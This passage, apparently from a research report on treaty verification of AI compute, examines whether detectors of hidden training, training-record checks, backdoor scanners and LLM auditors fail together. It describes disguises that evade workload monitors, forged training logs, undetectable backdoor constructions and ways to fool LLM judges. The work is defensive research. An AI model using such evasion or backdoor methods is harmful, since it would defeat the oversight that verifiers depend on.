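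Hardened workload detectors could also all come to rely on patterns that a Prover can't easily change, such as the total computation a training run needs, in which case sharing the same evidence would do little harm. The danger is greater if the parties all harden their detectors against the same list of disguises. Gargiulo and Kulp's disguised traces cover four strategies, and detectors trained on those four could all miss a fifth.

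## Whether workload detectors miss the same hidden training

Most of the evidence on shared failure comes from photographs and malware, but in 2026 researchers began to test detectors of hidden training directly. In April of that year, the survey *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found no published study that measured how often power-based detection of training raises false alarms. Four studies have since tested detectors against disguised training, using different sensors. None was designed to measure shared failure, but they show where each detector is weak, and one ran several detectors on the same recordings.

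### How training differs physically from inference

During inference, a model passes its input forward through the network's layers. A training step starts with the same forward pass. The chip then works back through the layers to calculate how each weight should change (the backward pass) and changes the weights (the optimizer update).

The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training on a text takes roughly three times as much energy as just processing it. Rahman and Tajdari argue in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that a Prover can spread this energy use over time or train less, but cannot avoid it. However, the threefold difference only holds for equal amounts of text. A power meter doesn't measure how much text a chip has processed, and a busy inference service can use as much energy as a training run.

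The optimizer update leaves a different trace, a brief dip in the chip's power, because it mostly moves weights in and out of memory and does little arithmetic. In a large cluster, the whole facility's power also rises and falls about once a second, as thousands of chips compute together and then pause to exchange results.

A detector has to use these changes over time, because the average mix of work can look the same with or without training. Rahman and Tajdari measured 286 ways of running a chip without training and found that 35% of them did about as much arithmetic per byte of memory traffic as training does.

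The extra energy is also harder to use than it seems, because operations don't all cost the same. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured costs from 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation on NVIDIA A100 chips. The cost depended mainly on the number format and on the values being multiplied. The meter gives only a total:

energy = declared operations × their cost + hidden operations × their cost + overhead

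To avoid accusing an honest Prover, the Verifier must accept any total that the declared work could have produced at its most expensive. The hidden work that it can't rule out is then at most:

(declared operations × (highest − lowest cost of declared work) + uncertainty in the overhead) ÷ lowest cost of hidden work

Hidden work must also fit into the time that declared work leaves free. With both limits, hidden work could in the worst case reach 116% of what the chip could do in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster format. This ceiling is calculated with every unknown at its worst value at once, but a schedule the researchers constructed still hid at least 41%. When they let the Verifier re-run the declared work under the same conditions and added further restrictions, the ceiling fell to 5.9%. Total energy is therefore much more informative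 when the Verifier can also check what the Prover declared.

### Two sensors and one kind of classifier

Rahman and Tajdari took readings once a second from counters built into NVIDIA chips, which measure nine quantities such as power, temperature and memory use. They did this during 1,404 runs on nine chip models, from a laptop part to the data-centre B200. Their classifier was a random forest, which in its deployed form first separates AI from other work and then separates training from inference. It uses 166 statistics to summarise each window of readings, usually 30 seconds long. It was 98.2% accurate and raised false alarms on 3.1% of windows without training.

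They then spent five rounds devising new disguises and retraining the forest on them. They also trained forests with one family of disguises left out and tested them on that family, to simulate a Prover who invents a new kind of disguise.

| Broad kind of disguise | Families tested | Detection of a family left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Changing how heavily the chip is used | 6 | 59–100% |
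| Using less memory | 1 | 98% |
| Imitating other workloads | 2 | 99–100% |
| Making training resemble inference | 3 | 87–100% |
| Combining several of these | 2 | 98–100% |
| Spreading the work over several chips | 4 | 99.6–100% |
| Exploiting knowledge of the detector | 2 | 43–87% |

The average was 92%, or 95% without the last row. The forest caught every run from families it had trained on, so the difficulty was with new ones. New disguises were much more effective when designed with access to the detector's internals, and cut detection by the previous round's forest to as little as 6%. A Prover that stole a detector could expect similar results until the Verifier noticed and retrained.

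The multi-chip results matter most for a treaty, since large training runs need thousands of chips. These results are encouraging, but the tests stopped at eight chips in one machine. All the results also assume that the reported counter values are accurate. The Prover's software normally reads the counters and could report false values, so the Verifier would need hardware that prevents this.

Training looked much the same across chip models. A forest trained on eight of the nine models was at least 99% accurate on undisguised work from the ninth, so a Verifier could use one detector at many sites. The result also suggests that detectors built by teams in two countries would learn much the same patterns, even if the teams recorded different chips.

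Gargiulo and Kulp used an external current probe, which took about ten million readings a second and didn't rely on counters that could be falsified. The probe responds only to changes in current, so it can't measure total energy. Most of the detector's 30 statistics describe how the signal is divided between slow and fast fluctuations. Both this team and Rahman and Tajdari's used a two-stage random forest, which each had found to be among the best approaches. Gargiulo and Kulp's model was 97% accurate in tests on 930 recordings of 17 open language models and 25 non-AI workloads.

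Gargiulo and Kulp's four disguises slowed training by between 28% and 69%. The forest, trained without examples of the disguise being tested, caught at least 99% of the recordings for three of them. The fourth disguise mixed inference with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adapts an existing model by training a small set of added weights. The forest caught between 48% and 88% of those recordings, a 95% interval that reflects differences among the language models. When they added a rule based directly on the power dip of an optimizer update, detection rose to at least 98%.

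That last figure probably overstates how well the detector works. Gargiulo and Kulp designed the rule after finding out which disguise got past the forest, so the figure doesn't show how well the system would handle a disguise they hadn't anticipated. They also set the rule's threshold so that it raised no false alarms on their recordings of permitted workloads, but it did add some on recordings they had kept out of this step. Still, the rule shows that the signal contained evidence of training that the forest missed.

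### Checks that learn only the declared work

A Verifier can build a detector without examples of training. Scher and Thiergart also described an approach in which the Verifier uses temporary access to the Prover's chips to record permitted work, and later flags whatever departs from it.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson tested such a check on one H200 with the same type of probe. The declared work was idling and two stages of inference, prompt processing (reading the request) and token generation (writing the answer). The check uses an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits recordings at random values of randomly chosen statistics. Unusual recordings end up alone after few splits and get a high score. Kimpson fitted the forest to one set of recordings of declared work and set the threshold at the score that 5% of a second such set exceeded.

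The check flagged at least 99.9% of five-second windows of hidden training, across five groups of disguises, without having learned from any examples of training. Run continuously over a day's recordings, it detected all 188 episodes of training that alternated with inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours, though the chip was idle for nearly all of that time. The disguises did not adapt to the check, and they did not include the LoRA mixture on which the two classifiers had done poorly. The margin was thin, since one hidden run scored as low as 0.658 against a threshold of 0.629, and a few windows of declared work scored up to 0.68.

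An alarm means only that the chip did something undeclared. The scores could not distinguish hidden training from other undeclared work, such as ordinary scientific computing, so inspectors would have to find out which it was.

The check relies on reference recordings of declared work, and Kimpson found two ways it can fail when those recordings are faulty. When idling was missing from both sets of recordings, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of idle time. Kimpson calls this a loud failure because the Verifier would notice it. When idling was missing from the first set but present in the second, idling's high scores raised the threshold above the scores of hidden training. The monitor then missed all 188 episodes of hidden training and raised no alarm on declared work. This failure is silent because the monitor looks the same as a working monitor that has no hidden training to detect.

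The monitor also failed silently when the reference contained training. The threshold is the score that 5% of the second set exceeds, so once about 5% of that set is training, the threshold falls among the scores that training produces. At that point the monitor missed every window of the hidden run that most resembled declared work. Kimpson therefore recommends that the Verifier witness the recording and later test the monitor with known training. Testing with undisguised training isn't enough, because the monitor that missed the hidden run still flagged more than 99% of it.

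Rival Verifiers could fail together if they share a reference. If three governments fit three different models to the same recording session, contamination in that session could make all three fail. Using separate sessions would help, and each Verifier needs several anyway, because one session may not represent other days. In one of Kimpson's tests, a detector whose reference came from a few minutes of token generation flagged 29% of token generation on other days.

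Other checks on declared work use different evidence. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that timestamps all traffic in and out of a data centre and stores a short digital fingerprint of it. The Prover must later show that its declared workloads account for that traffic. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) send a chip puzzles and time its answers, which arrive late if the chip is busy with something else. This gives a rough measure of how busy the chip is without relying on its counters, but it doesn't identify training. A contaminated power recording would not affect either method. Neither has a measured miss rate for disguised training, so they can't be compared with the other methods on that measure.

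### The rhythm of a whole facility

A meter on a facility's power supply gives much less detail than a probe on one chip, but it is easier to install and guard. Kimpson and colleagues designed their tracker for such a meter. It cuts five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second frames and measures how far each frequency near one cycle a second stands out in each frame. It then searches for the path from frame to frame with the highest score:

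score = (sum of how far the path's frequency stands out in each frame − sum of its jumps between frames) ÷ number of frames

A real run's rhythm drifts, for example when a chip overheats or a network link slows down. The path incurs little penalty for following a slow drift, while the larger penalty for jumps stops it from linking up random noise.

The researchers simulated the data because real facility measurements are proprietary. They based their model of training on published figures, including a 30% drop in power during each pause, but had to build the model of inference themselves. In simulation, the tracker detected at least 96% of undisguised training, with false alarms in 1% of windows, when the meter took at least two readings a second and averaged each over no more than half a second.

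Large variation in the amount of work per training step was the only one of eight kinds of disguise that hid many runs. Its strongest form hid 73% of five-minute windows. It didn't slow the chips, but in experiments with a small language model it increased the computation needed to reach the same result by 93%, or 81% after tuning.

A day contains 288 such windows. If every window had an independent 27% chance of exposing the run, practically no run would last the day. In the simulation, 13% of runs did, under a test that would wrongly flag about one honest facility in a thousand. They lasted because detection depended on the speed of a run's rhythm, so a disguise that worked in one window tended to work in others. At some speeds the tracker flagged only 1% to 7% of windows, hour after hour, and 25 of the 200 simulated runs would probably have escaped this test however long it continued.

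Kimpson and colleagues also tested a simple sum of statistics, a logistic regression and a random forest on the same simulated traces. All three wrongly flagged five kinds of non-training load in at least 97% of traces. One of these loads did everything that training does and then discarded the result. Its power trace is identical to that of training, so no model that uses only power data could tell them apart. On an irregular training run, the sum caught 59% of traces, the logistic regression 47% and the random forest 100%. A better model did help in this case, but the other two rules added nothing to the random forest because it had already caught every trace.

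### Whether the weak spots coincide

| Study | Sensor | Evidence | Weakest against | Detection there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Counters on the chip | Nine chip models | LoRA mixed with inference, designed with knowledge of the detector | 43% |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current probe on one chip | One H200 | LoRA mixed with inference | 48–88%; at least 98% with the added rule |
| Kimpson | Current probe on one chip | One H200 | Faulty reference recordings | 0% in the worst cases |
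| Kimpson and colleagues | Facility power meter | Simulation | Varying the work per training step | 27% of windows; 87% of runs over a day |

The two classifiers were weakest against the same kind of disguise, even though one used slow counters and the other a fast probe. The cause could be physical, since LoRA changes few weights and its optimizer update is therefore short, filling about 1% of Gargiulo and Kulp's five-second recordings. The shared method probably also contributes, because both forests use statistics for a whole window, and an event that fills 1% of the window barely changes them. For the probe, the added rule recovered most of the missed recordings from the same signal, which suggests that the method was at fault. The same repair may not work for the counter-based detector, because an event of about a twentieth of a second would usually fall between readings taken once a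 second.

The choice of tests also contributed to the match. Gargiulo and Kulp tried only four disguises, and Rahman and Tajdari had already reported that this one was the hardest. The match is incomplete, because Rahman and Tajdari's forest caught only 59% of one family that kept the chip's workload low, while Gargiulo and Kulp's caught every throttled run. The two studies may not have slowed the chip in the same way, though.

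How much it helps a Prover that detectors miss LoRA training depends on the agreement. LoRA restricts what training can change, so it suits adapting an existing model better than building a new one. Missing some LoRA training could therefore be acceptable under a treaty that limits only very large training runs, but not under a ban on all undeclared training.

Both detectors are vulnerable to this kind of disguise, but they may not miss the same runs. The counter-based forest missed 57% of the disguised runs it was tested on, and the probe-based forest missed up to 52% before the added rule. If both had monitored the same runs and missed 57% and 52% of them, between 9% and 52% would have escaped both, or about 30% if their failures were independent. With the added rule, the probe-based forest misses at most 2%, so at most 2% could escape both. These limits assume that the disguises were interchangeable,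 but Rahman and Tajdari tuned theirs to their own detector, while Gargiulo and Kulp did not.

The facility tracker's weak spot seems to be different. Kimpson and colleagues point out that none of Gargiulo and Kulp's disguises varied the real work in each step. The closest match in Rahman and Tajdari's tests was probably a family that varied the amount of work in each update, and their forest caught all of it. Nobody has tried the LoRA mixture on the facility tracker.

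A Prover that faced both a probe and a facility meter might have to combine the two disguises. The LoRA mixture reduced training speed by 34% to 69%, and varying the work required 93% more computation. If these overheads multiplied, the hidden training would take about three to six times as long. Rahman and Tajdari likewise expect the burden of evasion to add up over several layers of monitoring. No experiment has shown whether the overheads multiply, or whether either disguise would still work alongside the other.

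All these detectors rely at least partly on electrical power, so they are less diverse than the list of sensors suggests. An operator might install equipment that smooths a facility's power for the grid's sake, and this could hide the rhythm in the power draw from every detector that reads the same external meter. A meter closer to the chips would still register the rhythm. Traffic records would provide more distinct evidence, although Scher and Thiergart doubt that communication between chips in one server can distinguish training from inference, since both benefit from splitting work among chips.

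### One hidden run and five detectors

Kimpson's study includes a small test of two detectors on the same inputs. In three of its recorded runs, training took place beside permitted inference on one chip. Kimpson refitted two forests from Gargiulo and Kulp's published recipe and data, one without their disguised recordings and one with them, and applied both to these runs. The forest trained with the disguised recordings caught all three runs, but it also flagged all permitted prompt processing as training. The other flagged only 2.4% of prompt processing but missed one of the three runs completely.

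Three further detectors scored the run that the second forest missed:

| Detector | What it learned from | Hidden training flagged | Permitted prompt processing flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published forest | Gargiulo and Kulp's undisguised recordings | 0% | 2.4% |
| Published forest, hardened | The same, plus their disguised recordings | 100% | 100% |
| Replica of the first forest | New recordings made to the same design | 0.6% | 100% |
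| Forest fitted on the monitored chip | Its declared work, training and other disguises | 100% | 4% |
| Declared-work check | Its declared work only | 100% | 0.6% |

The two published forests disagree almost as much as two detectors can, but combining them helps a Verifier little. If a flag from either forest starts an inquiry, the Verifier catches the hidden run but also investigates every stretch of prompt processing, exactly as it would with the hardened forest alone. If an inquiry requires flags from both, the Verifier gets almost no false alarms but also almost never detects the hidden run.

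The first and third rows are more worrying. These forests were built by the same method but trained on separate sets of recordings, neither of which included disguises. The first missed every window of the run, so the 99.4% that the third missed got past both. Two governments that independently followed the published method could have missed the same run on the same evidence. A single run can't show how often detectors fail together, but this one shows that they can do so even when trained on separate recordings.

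The last two detectors caught the run with the same type of probe, and both had been trained on the declared work of the chip they were monitoring. Another classifier, trained on that work but on no disguised examples, also flagged the whole run. In this case, training on the chip's declared work seems to have mattered more than training on disguised examples.

The comparison has three limitations. Kimpson's version of the published forest was 91% accurate on Gargiulo and Kulp's own data, below the 97% they reported, partly because the equipment and statistics differed. The published forests used a standard threshold, while Kimpson set the other detectors' thresholds from declared recordings. The low false-alarm figures in the last two rows were measured on prompt processing that those detectors had trained on.

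### The experiment that is still missing

No published study appears to have scored the same disguised runs on separately built detectors that use different sensors. Rahman and Tajdari came closest. They recorded one desktop computer's chip counters and wall-socket power at the same time for 49 workloads, including 36 disguised runs, but did not build a second detector from the wall readings.

In Rahman and Tajdari's simultaneous recordings, wall power largely followed the chip's counters, with a correlation of 0.88. But in four families of disguise, the rest of the computer used 180 to 230 watts, compared with 68 to 80 watts during ordinary AI and scientific work. The disguise kept the main processor busy, which the chip's counters don't register. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that a detector that also used wall power would catch evasion that the counters miss. The benefit might be smaller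 than they suggest, since the counter-based forest already caught three of the four families every time and the fourth 87% of the time. The four did not include the families it detected least reliably, and the recordings included no disguises designed with knowledge of the detector.

A proper test would put several sensors on one cluster: the chip counters, a current probe, a network tap and a meter on the shared power supply. Two teams that did not share data or code would each build one detector for every sensor and then stop changing them. Researchers could compare three kinds of pair:

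| Pair of detectors | What a low rate of shared misses would suggest |
|---|---|
| Same sensor, different teams | Separate development is enough |
| Different sensors, same team | Different measurements are enough |
| Different sensors, different teams | The two together are enough, though not which one matters |

A third group would prepare the disguised runs, designing some to fool one detector, some to fool the other and some to fool both. Each detector would score every run, including those designed to fool only the other. The group would also have to confirm that each run trained a model and record how much the disguise hindered training, because a disguise that prevents learning is no threat. The test should also include many kinds of honest workloads. Without them it would not measure false alarms, and a detector like the hardened forest would look excellent.

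The main result would be a count of runs that escaped both detectors, broken down by kind of disguise. Suppose each detector misses 40 of 200 runs. Independent failures would produce about 8 shared misses, while 40 shared misses would mean that the second detector had added nothing. The count should be of whole runs, because a long run yields thousands of windows that tend to succeed or fail together. A few hundred runs would be enough to distinguish 8 shared misses from 40. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of runs escape both detectors would take about 300 runs with no shared misses, and the result would cover only the kinds of disguise that the third group had thought of.

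## Whether checks on training claims and model weights fail together

A workload detector can show that a chip is training, but not which model it is training or on what data. For declared runs, the Verifier would also check the Prover's records and the finished weights. Most checks on training records are fixed tests in which the Verifier repeats a calculation and compares the answer with a limit. Adversarial transfer in the usual sense doesn't apply to these tests, because they don't use a learned classifier that could be fooled. They can still fail together, because Verifiers that apply the same test to the same record will usually reach the same verdict.

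### Re-running part of a training run

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, designed a re-run check by which a developer can show that it did the work of training a model. Besides snapshots of the weights, the Prover logs its settings and the examples it used in each step, and it commits to a digital fingerprint of the examples so that it can't swap them later. The Verifier first checks that the starting weights look like random draws from the declared distribution, or that they come with a proof of their own. It then re-runs segments and compares each result with the next weights in the log:

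accept if distance(re-run weights, logged weights) ≤ δ

The tolerance δ is necessary because even re-running genuine training doesn't reproduce the result exactly. Chips round their results and may add numbers in a different order, and the small differences build up. Jia and colleagues would calibrate δ for the hardware, model and data before verification starts, and they suggest that the law could set an acceptable range. To save computation, the Verifier re-runs only the segments in which the weights moved furthest, where Jia and colleagues expect a forger's errors to be easiest to detect.

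*Proof-of-Learning: Definitions and Practice* (2021) argued that forging a log by running training backwards would take at least as much computation as training. But later researchers found other ways to satisfy the test, and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) says the resulting false proofs take little computation to generate. The original scheme was also meant to stop people from claiming credit for training they didn't do, whereas a state hiding a forbidden run might be willing to use more computation on a forgery than honest training would need.

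### When every Verifier uses the same tolerance

Suppose three governments re-run the same forged segment, each on its own chips. Honest re-runs end within 1 unit of a common point, and all three governments set δ at 5 units to avoid false accusations. If the forged weights lie 3 units from that point, each government will measure a distance between 2 and 4 units and accept the record. Separate chips and separately written software make no difference, because the forgery is within the δ that all three use. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out that a distance reduces a huge set of weights to one number, which means that many different sets could fall below δ.

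Using different tolerances would give no more protection than using the strictest one alone. If the limits were 4, 5 and 8 units, a record that passed the first would pass the others too. The governments might do better to measure distance in different ways. One could add up the changes across the whole model while another looked for the largest change in any single layer. A forgery would then have to be close to the honest result by both measures.

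Re-running different segments also helps. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, calculate the chance of missing a record in which the Prover has completely fabricated a share *s* of the segments, if the Verifier re-runs *k* segments chosen at random:

chance of missing the forgery ≤ (1 − *s*)^*k*

If 5% of segments are fabricated and a government re-runs 20 chosen at random, it has up to a 36% chance of missing them all. If three governments each draw their own 20, the chance falls to 4.6%, the same as if one government re-ran 60. The draws must stay secret until the Prover has committed to its record. If the governments instead followed the rule of checking the largest updates, all three would choose the same segments, and the Prover could predict which ones.

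More sampling doesn't help catch a forgery that stays within the tolerance everywhere. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026) makes this point about a broader class of AI workflows.

### A learned judge of training records

Nguyen and colleagues also tested learned verifiers on training records. The Prover submits gradient statistics for every step. The Verifier does its own training run with the declared settings and trains an anomaly detector on the same statistics from that run. They tried this on 2,700 runs of three small networks.

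The statistics exposed some kinds of tampering. One such statistic is the square of the average gradient entry divided by the average squared entry. If a cheat reverses the signs of a share *s* of the entries, the average is multiplied by 1 − 2*s* while the squares stay the same, so the statistic falls to (1 − 2*s*)² of its original value. Reversing a quarter of the signs cuts it to 25%.

But none of the statistical detectors tested could separate honest runs from fabricated ones that replayed genuine statistics. The detectors used different methods, including an isolation forest like the one in Kimpson's power check, but they all failed because the fabricated evidence looked like evidence from an honest run. Re-running segments caught the fabrications. So in this experiment, adding a second kind of evidence helped, while using a different model on the same evidence did not. However, with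 the Verifier's own run included, verification took between 1.5 and 2.3 times as much compute as training the model once, which would be impractical for the largest models.

### Checks on the training data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, set a harder goal than proof-of-learning. The Verifier must confirm which data produced a model, even if the Prover is willing to put more resources into a forgery than into honest training. They keep the re-runs and add two tests that need little enough computation to apply to every segment.

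The first test uses the fact that a model briefly remembers the examples it has just seen. For any example and any saved set of weights:

memorisation = average loss on held-out examples − loss on this example

In an honest record, the training examples from a segment score highest, on average, at the checkpoint immediately after it. Invented checkpoints lack this pattern. In tests on GPT-2, a small language model, checking for the pattern with only 1% of the training examples exposed a series of fake checkpoints made by blending two real ones. The pattern was clearer in larger models, up to one billion parameters, the largest size tested.

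The second test stops the Prover from choosing convenient starting weights or data order. A fingerprint of the whole dataset, combined with a short number the Prover picks, determines both. Changing a single bit of the data changes the entire order, so a record that fits one dataset will almost certainly not fit another. Together, the two tests add about 1.3% to the cost of training.

With re-runs, these methods addressed every scalable forgery published by 2023. However, they can miss added data. If the Prover trains on secret examples alongside the declared ones, the Verifier can't test whether the model remembers the secret examples, because the Verifier has never seen them. All Verifiers with the same record share this weakness, whatever memorisation test they use. Re-running an affected segment would reveal the addition, and a large addition in a few segments makes the weights move suspiciously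 far. But Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest addition in a few segments would get through. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) also reports low detection rates for added data when a Verifier relies on memorisation. Accounting for chip time could catch some of what these tests miss, since the extra examples take time to process.

### Removing the tolerance

*The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) treats training as inherently impossible to reproduce exactly, which would mean that a mismatch between two fingerprints proves nothing. Other researchers have found ways to make training reproducible. *Verde* (2025) describes a software library that performs arithmetic in a fixed order, so different chips produce identical results. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) describes a method that stores rounding decisions for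 an auditor to follow, and suggests that two competing companies could audit each other this way. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) applies exact matching to inference, so a Prover can't dismiss a discrepancy as noise.

If honest re-runs match exactly, the Verifiers can set the tolerance to zero, so a forgery cannot pass by staying within a margin of error they all allow. The Verifiers would then all depend on the same software for exact arithmetic, but they could at least inspect it in advance.

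Liu and Sharma combine exact replay of randomly chosen steps with a compact fingerprint of the weights at every update. This made training at most 19% longer on models of up to two billion parameters. Their practical version relies on a scrambled program that runs on the Prover's own machine, and they assume that the Prover can't alter or imitate it. If a Prover did either, every Verifier would accept its false certificate. They also describe a slower version that relies on cryptographic proofs.

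Even an exact re-run confirms only that the declared program and data produced the logged weights, so a program that copies in hidden weights would give every Verifier a perfect match. Baker and colleagues say that testing for code and data built to deceive partial re-runs is an open research problem.

### Scanning the weights for backdoors

An accurate training record doesn't guarantee that a model is safe, because a few examples in the declared data could plant a backdoor. Choi and colleagues say their method can't detect backdoors inserted through small additions of data, or attacks that change the weights only slightly. A Verifier would therefore also want to scan the finished model.

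Some scanners search for a small change to inputs that makes the model give the same answer to many of them, as a trigger would. Others record the model's internal activity and look for a group of inputs that it processes unusually. Still others are classifiers trained on the weights of clean and backdoored networks.

Every scanner depends on an assumption about what a backdoor looks like. Scanners that search for small triggers may all miss a trigger spread thinly over the whole input. Classifiers may miss the same backdoors if their builders trained them on the same kinds of planted backdoor. A Prover who knows how a scanner works can also train the backdoored model to look normal to it.

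Scanners that look for different traces should share fewer failures. As with workload detectors, though, a Verifier could confirm this only by running the scanners on the same models, including some built to evade all of them.

### Backdoors that no efficient detector can find

For some backdoors, no choice of scanners would be good enough. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, under standard assumptions in cryptography. They call a backdoor undetectable if every efficient algorithm flags backdoored models and clean models at almost exactly the same rate:

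chance of flagging a backdoored model ≈ chance of flagging a clean one

"Efficient" means the algorithm's running time doesn't grow explosively with the size of the problem. A detector that took longer than the age of the universe to run might succeed, but it would be no use to a Verifier.

Their first construction uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The planter adds a step to the model that checks whether one part of the input is a valid signature for the rest. If it is, the model gives the answer the planter wants; otherwise, it behaves as before. A tester who can only send inputs and read answers would have to forge a signature to find any difference. Someone who can read the weights might notice the added step.

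Their second construction withstands even a full inspection of the weights, but they proved this only for certain simple networks whose first layer consists of random numbers that training doesn't change. The planter draws those numbers from a slightly altered distribution, then trains the rest of the network honestly. Telling the altered numbers from ordinary ones would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable.

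Using diverse scanners can't help here, even if their failures are entirely independent, because no efficient scanner can detect the backdoor. Several efficient scanners, together with any efficient rule for combining their verdicts, make up a single efficient algorithm, so the theorem covers them too. Suppose ten scanners each flag 1% of clean models, independently of one another. Then 9.6% of clean models will be flagged by at least one scanner. About 9.6% of backdoored models will be too, so a flag gives the Verifier no evidence of a backdoor.

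The theorem doesn't show that real scanners miss the backdoors people usually plant, or that the second construction works in a modern language model. The Verifier can also use other evidence. In the first construction, the planter adds machinery to the model, which should appear as a difference from the declared design. In the second, the backdoor depends on the planter choosing the random numbers, and the seeding rule that Choi and colleagues propose would take most of that choice away. Checking how the Prover made the model could therefore catch a backdoor that no scan of the finished weights would reveal.

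### Language models as auditors

Somebody still has to read the Prover's code, data and records, but there may be too much for people to read. Baker and colleagues suggest using AI auditors. If several governments each used a language model from a different developer, they might hope the models would make different mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes, using two large collections of multiple-choice answers. In one, 71 models had answered about 14,000 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random among the wrong options. In the other, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed on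 wrong answers more often, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

These percentages don't apply directly to an audit with a yes-or-no verdict. Such an audit has only one possible wrong answer for each program, so two auditors that are both wrong always agree. The Verifier needs to know how often both are wrong about the same program.

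Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that comes closer. Its simplest form is:

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

With two possible verdicts, two independent auditors that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% of cases. If two auditors with that accuracy agree on 91%, their similarity is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5, which is their agreement above 82% divided by the most it could be. When two auditors are equally accurate, this number equals the correlation ρ between their errors. The full version also accounts for each model's confidence in its answers.

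Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each one with models from other developers in the same group. Models in the more capable groups made more similar mistakes. Differences in question difficulty explained little of this trend. In a separate test, nine models graded other models' answers and gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A Verifier's auditor might likewise be too lenient towards records or code that a similar model had written.

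Both studies tested models much weaker than today's. If the trend has continued, current auditors would make fewer mistakes but have a larger fraction of them in common.

### Nine judges and two votes

Kohli tested nine judges from seven model families and found that together they were worth only about two independent votes. Their tasks included deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items from the main dataset, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Ambiguous items don't explain this, because the panel was still worth only 2.67 independent votes on items where at least 80% of people agreed.

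Errors were only slightly less correlated between judges from different developers, at about 0.39 on average, than between judges from the same developer, at about 0.44. The three pairs with the most correlated errors all combined judges from different developers, such as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.60. One reason may be that developers train on overlapping data, and some also train on other models' answers.

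| Task | Majority of nine judges | Best single judge | Predicted if judges erred independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| The same task with other sentences (SNLI) | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Which explanation is more plausible? (AlphaNLI) | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Which of two answers is better? (RewardBench) | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

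Defenders of panels can reply that a Verifier won't know which judge is best without the correct answers, so the fair comparison is with a typical judge. On the first task, the panel was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than the nine judges' average of 67.5%. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga et al., 2024) found that panels of smaller, varied models outperformed a single large judge on six datasets. *SynthAVE* (2026), which applies Kohli's method to labels for online shopping data, calculates that a panel of 21 judge configurations was worth only about 2.6 votes, yet the panel beat every individual judge.

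A Verifier could also act on a single dissent instead of a majority. On Kohli's main dataset, this rule would miss only the 5.1% of items that every judge got wrong, whereas the best judge alone got 28.2% wrong. But at least one judge was wrong on 71% of items, so the Verifier would face frequent false alarms if an audit worked the same way.

Giving the auditors different evidence may help more than adding models. In *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) asked small language models to approve or reject actions that an AI agent had proposed, such as changing a database. Some of the records the models saw were out of date. When an action needed approval from two different models that relied on the same source, they approved 62.9% of unsafe actions. When the second model used an independent source, the figure fell to 22.9%. Overall, changing the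 source reduced wrong approvals by 40.9 percentage points, while changing the model reduced them by 11.3.

Some of that gain may have come from greater caution. With the independent source, one model on its own wrongly rejected 63% of safe actions, up from 31%. A second source also showed no benefit in a separate test on financial questions. Still, an auditor that reads the Prover's logs is in a similar position to a model that reads stale records. A second auditor with the same logs can repeat the first one's error, but one with data from a network tap might notice that something is missing from the logs.

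### Shared mistakes and deliberate deception

Most of these studies used questions that weren't designed to fool a model. They show that language models share mistakes, but not that an attack made on one model will work on another. For instance, the images that Schaeffer and colleagues made to fool particular vision-language models failed against almost all others.

Some deliberate tricks don't require a surrogate model. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that many judges accepted trivial answers, and that OpenAI's GPT-4o approved up to 35% of answers that contained only punctuation.

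A Prover could also exploit ordinary shared mistakes without constructing adversarial examples. It could write many versions of a program that hides forbidden training, show them to several public models, and keep the versions that all of them approve. If the Verifier's auditor makes similar mistakes, those versions are more likely than usual to get past it. It is unclear how much more likely, because none of these studies tested this.

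Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes a way to measure a related risk, that an auditor overlooks flaws in code written by a similar model:

ratio = auditor's miss rate on that model's flaws ÷ its miss rate on flaws planted independently

If an auditor misses 30% of the first kind and 10% of the second, the ratio is 3, whereas independent failures would give a ratio of 1. There is some reason to expect a high ratio. Ghanem cites an analysis of about 331,000 programs written by nine language models, which found that at least 62% were vulnerable and that the models made broadly the same errors. But Ghanem only hypothesizes that models fail together when they write, defend and test software.

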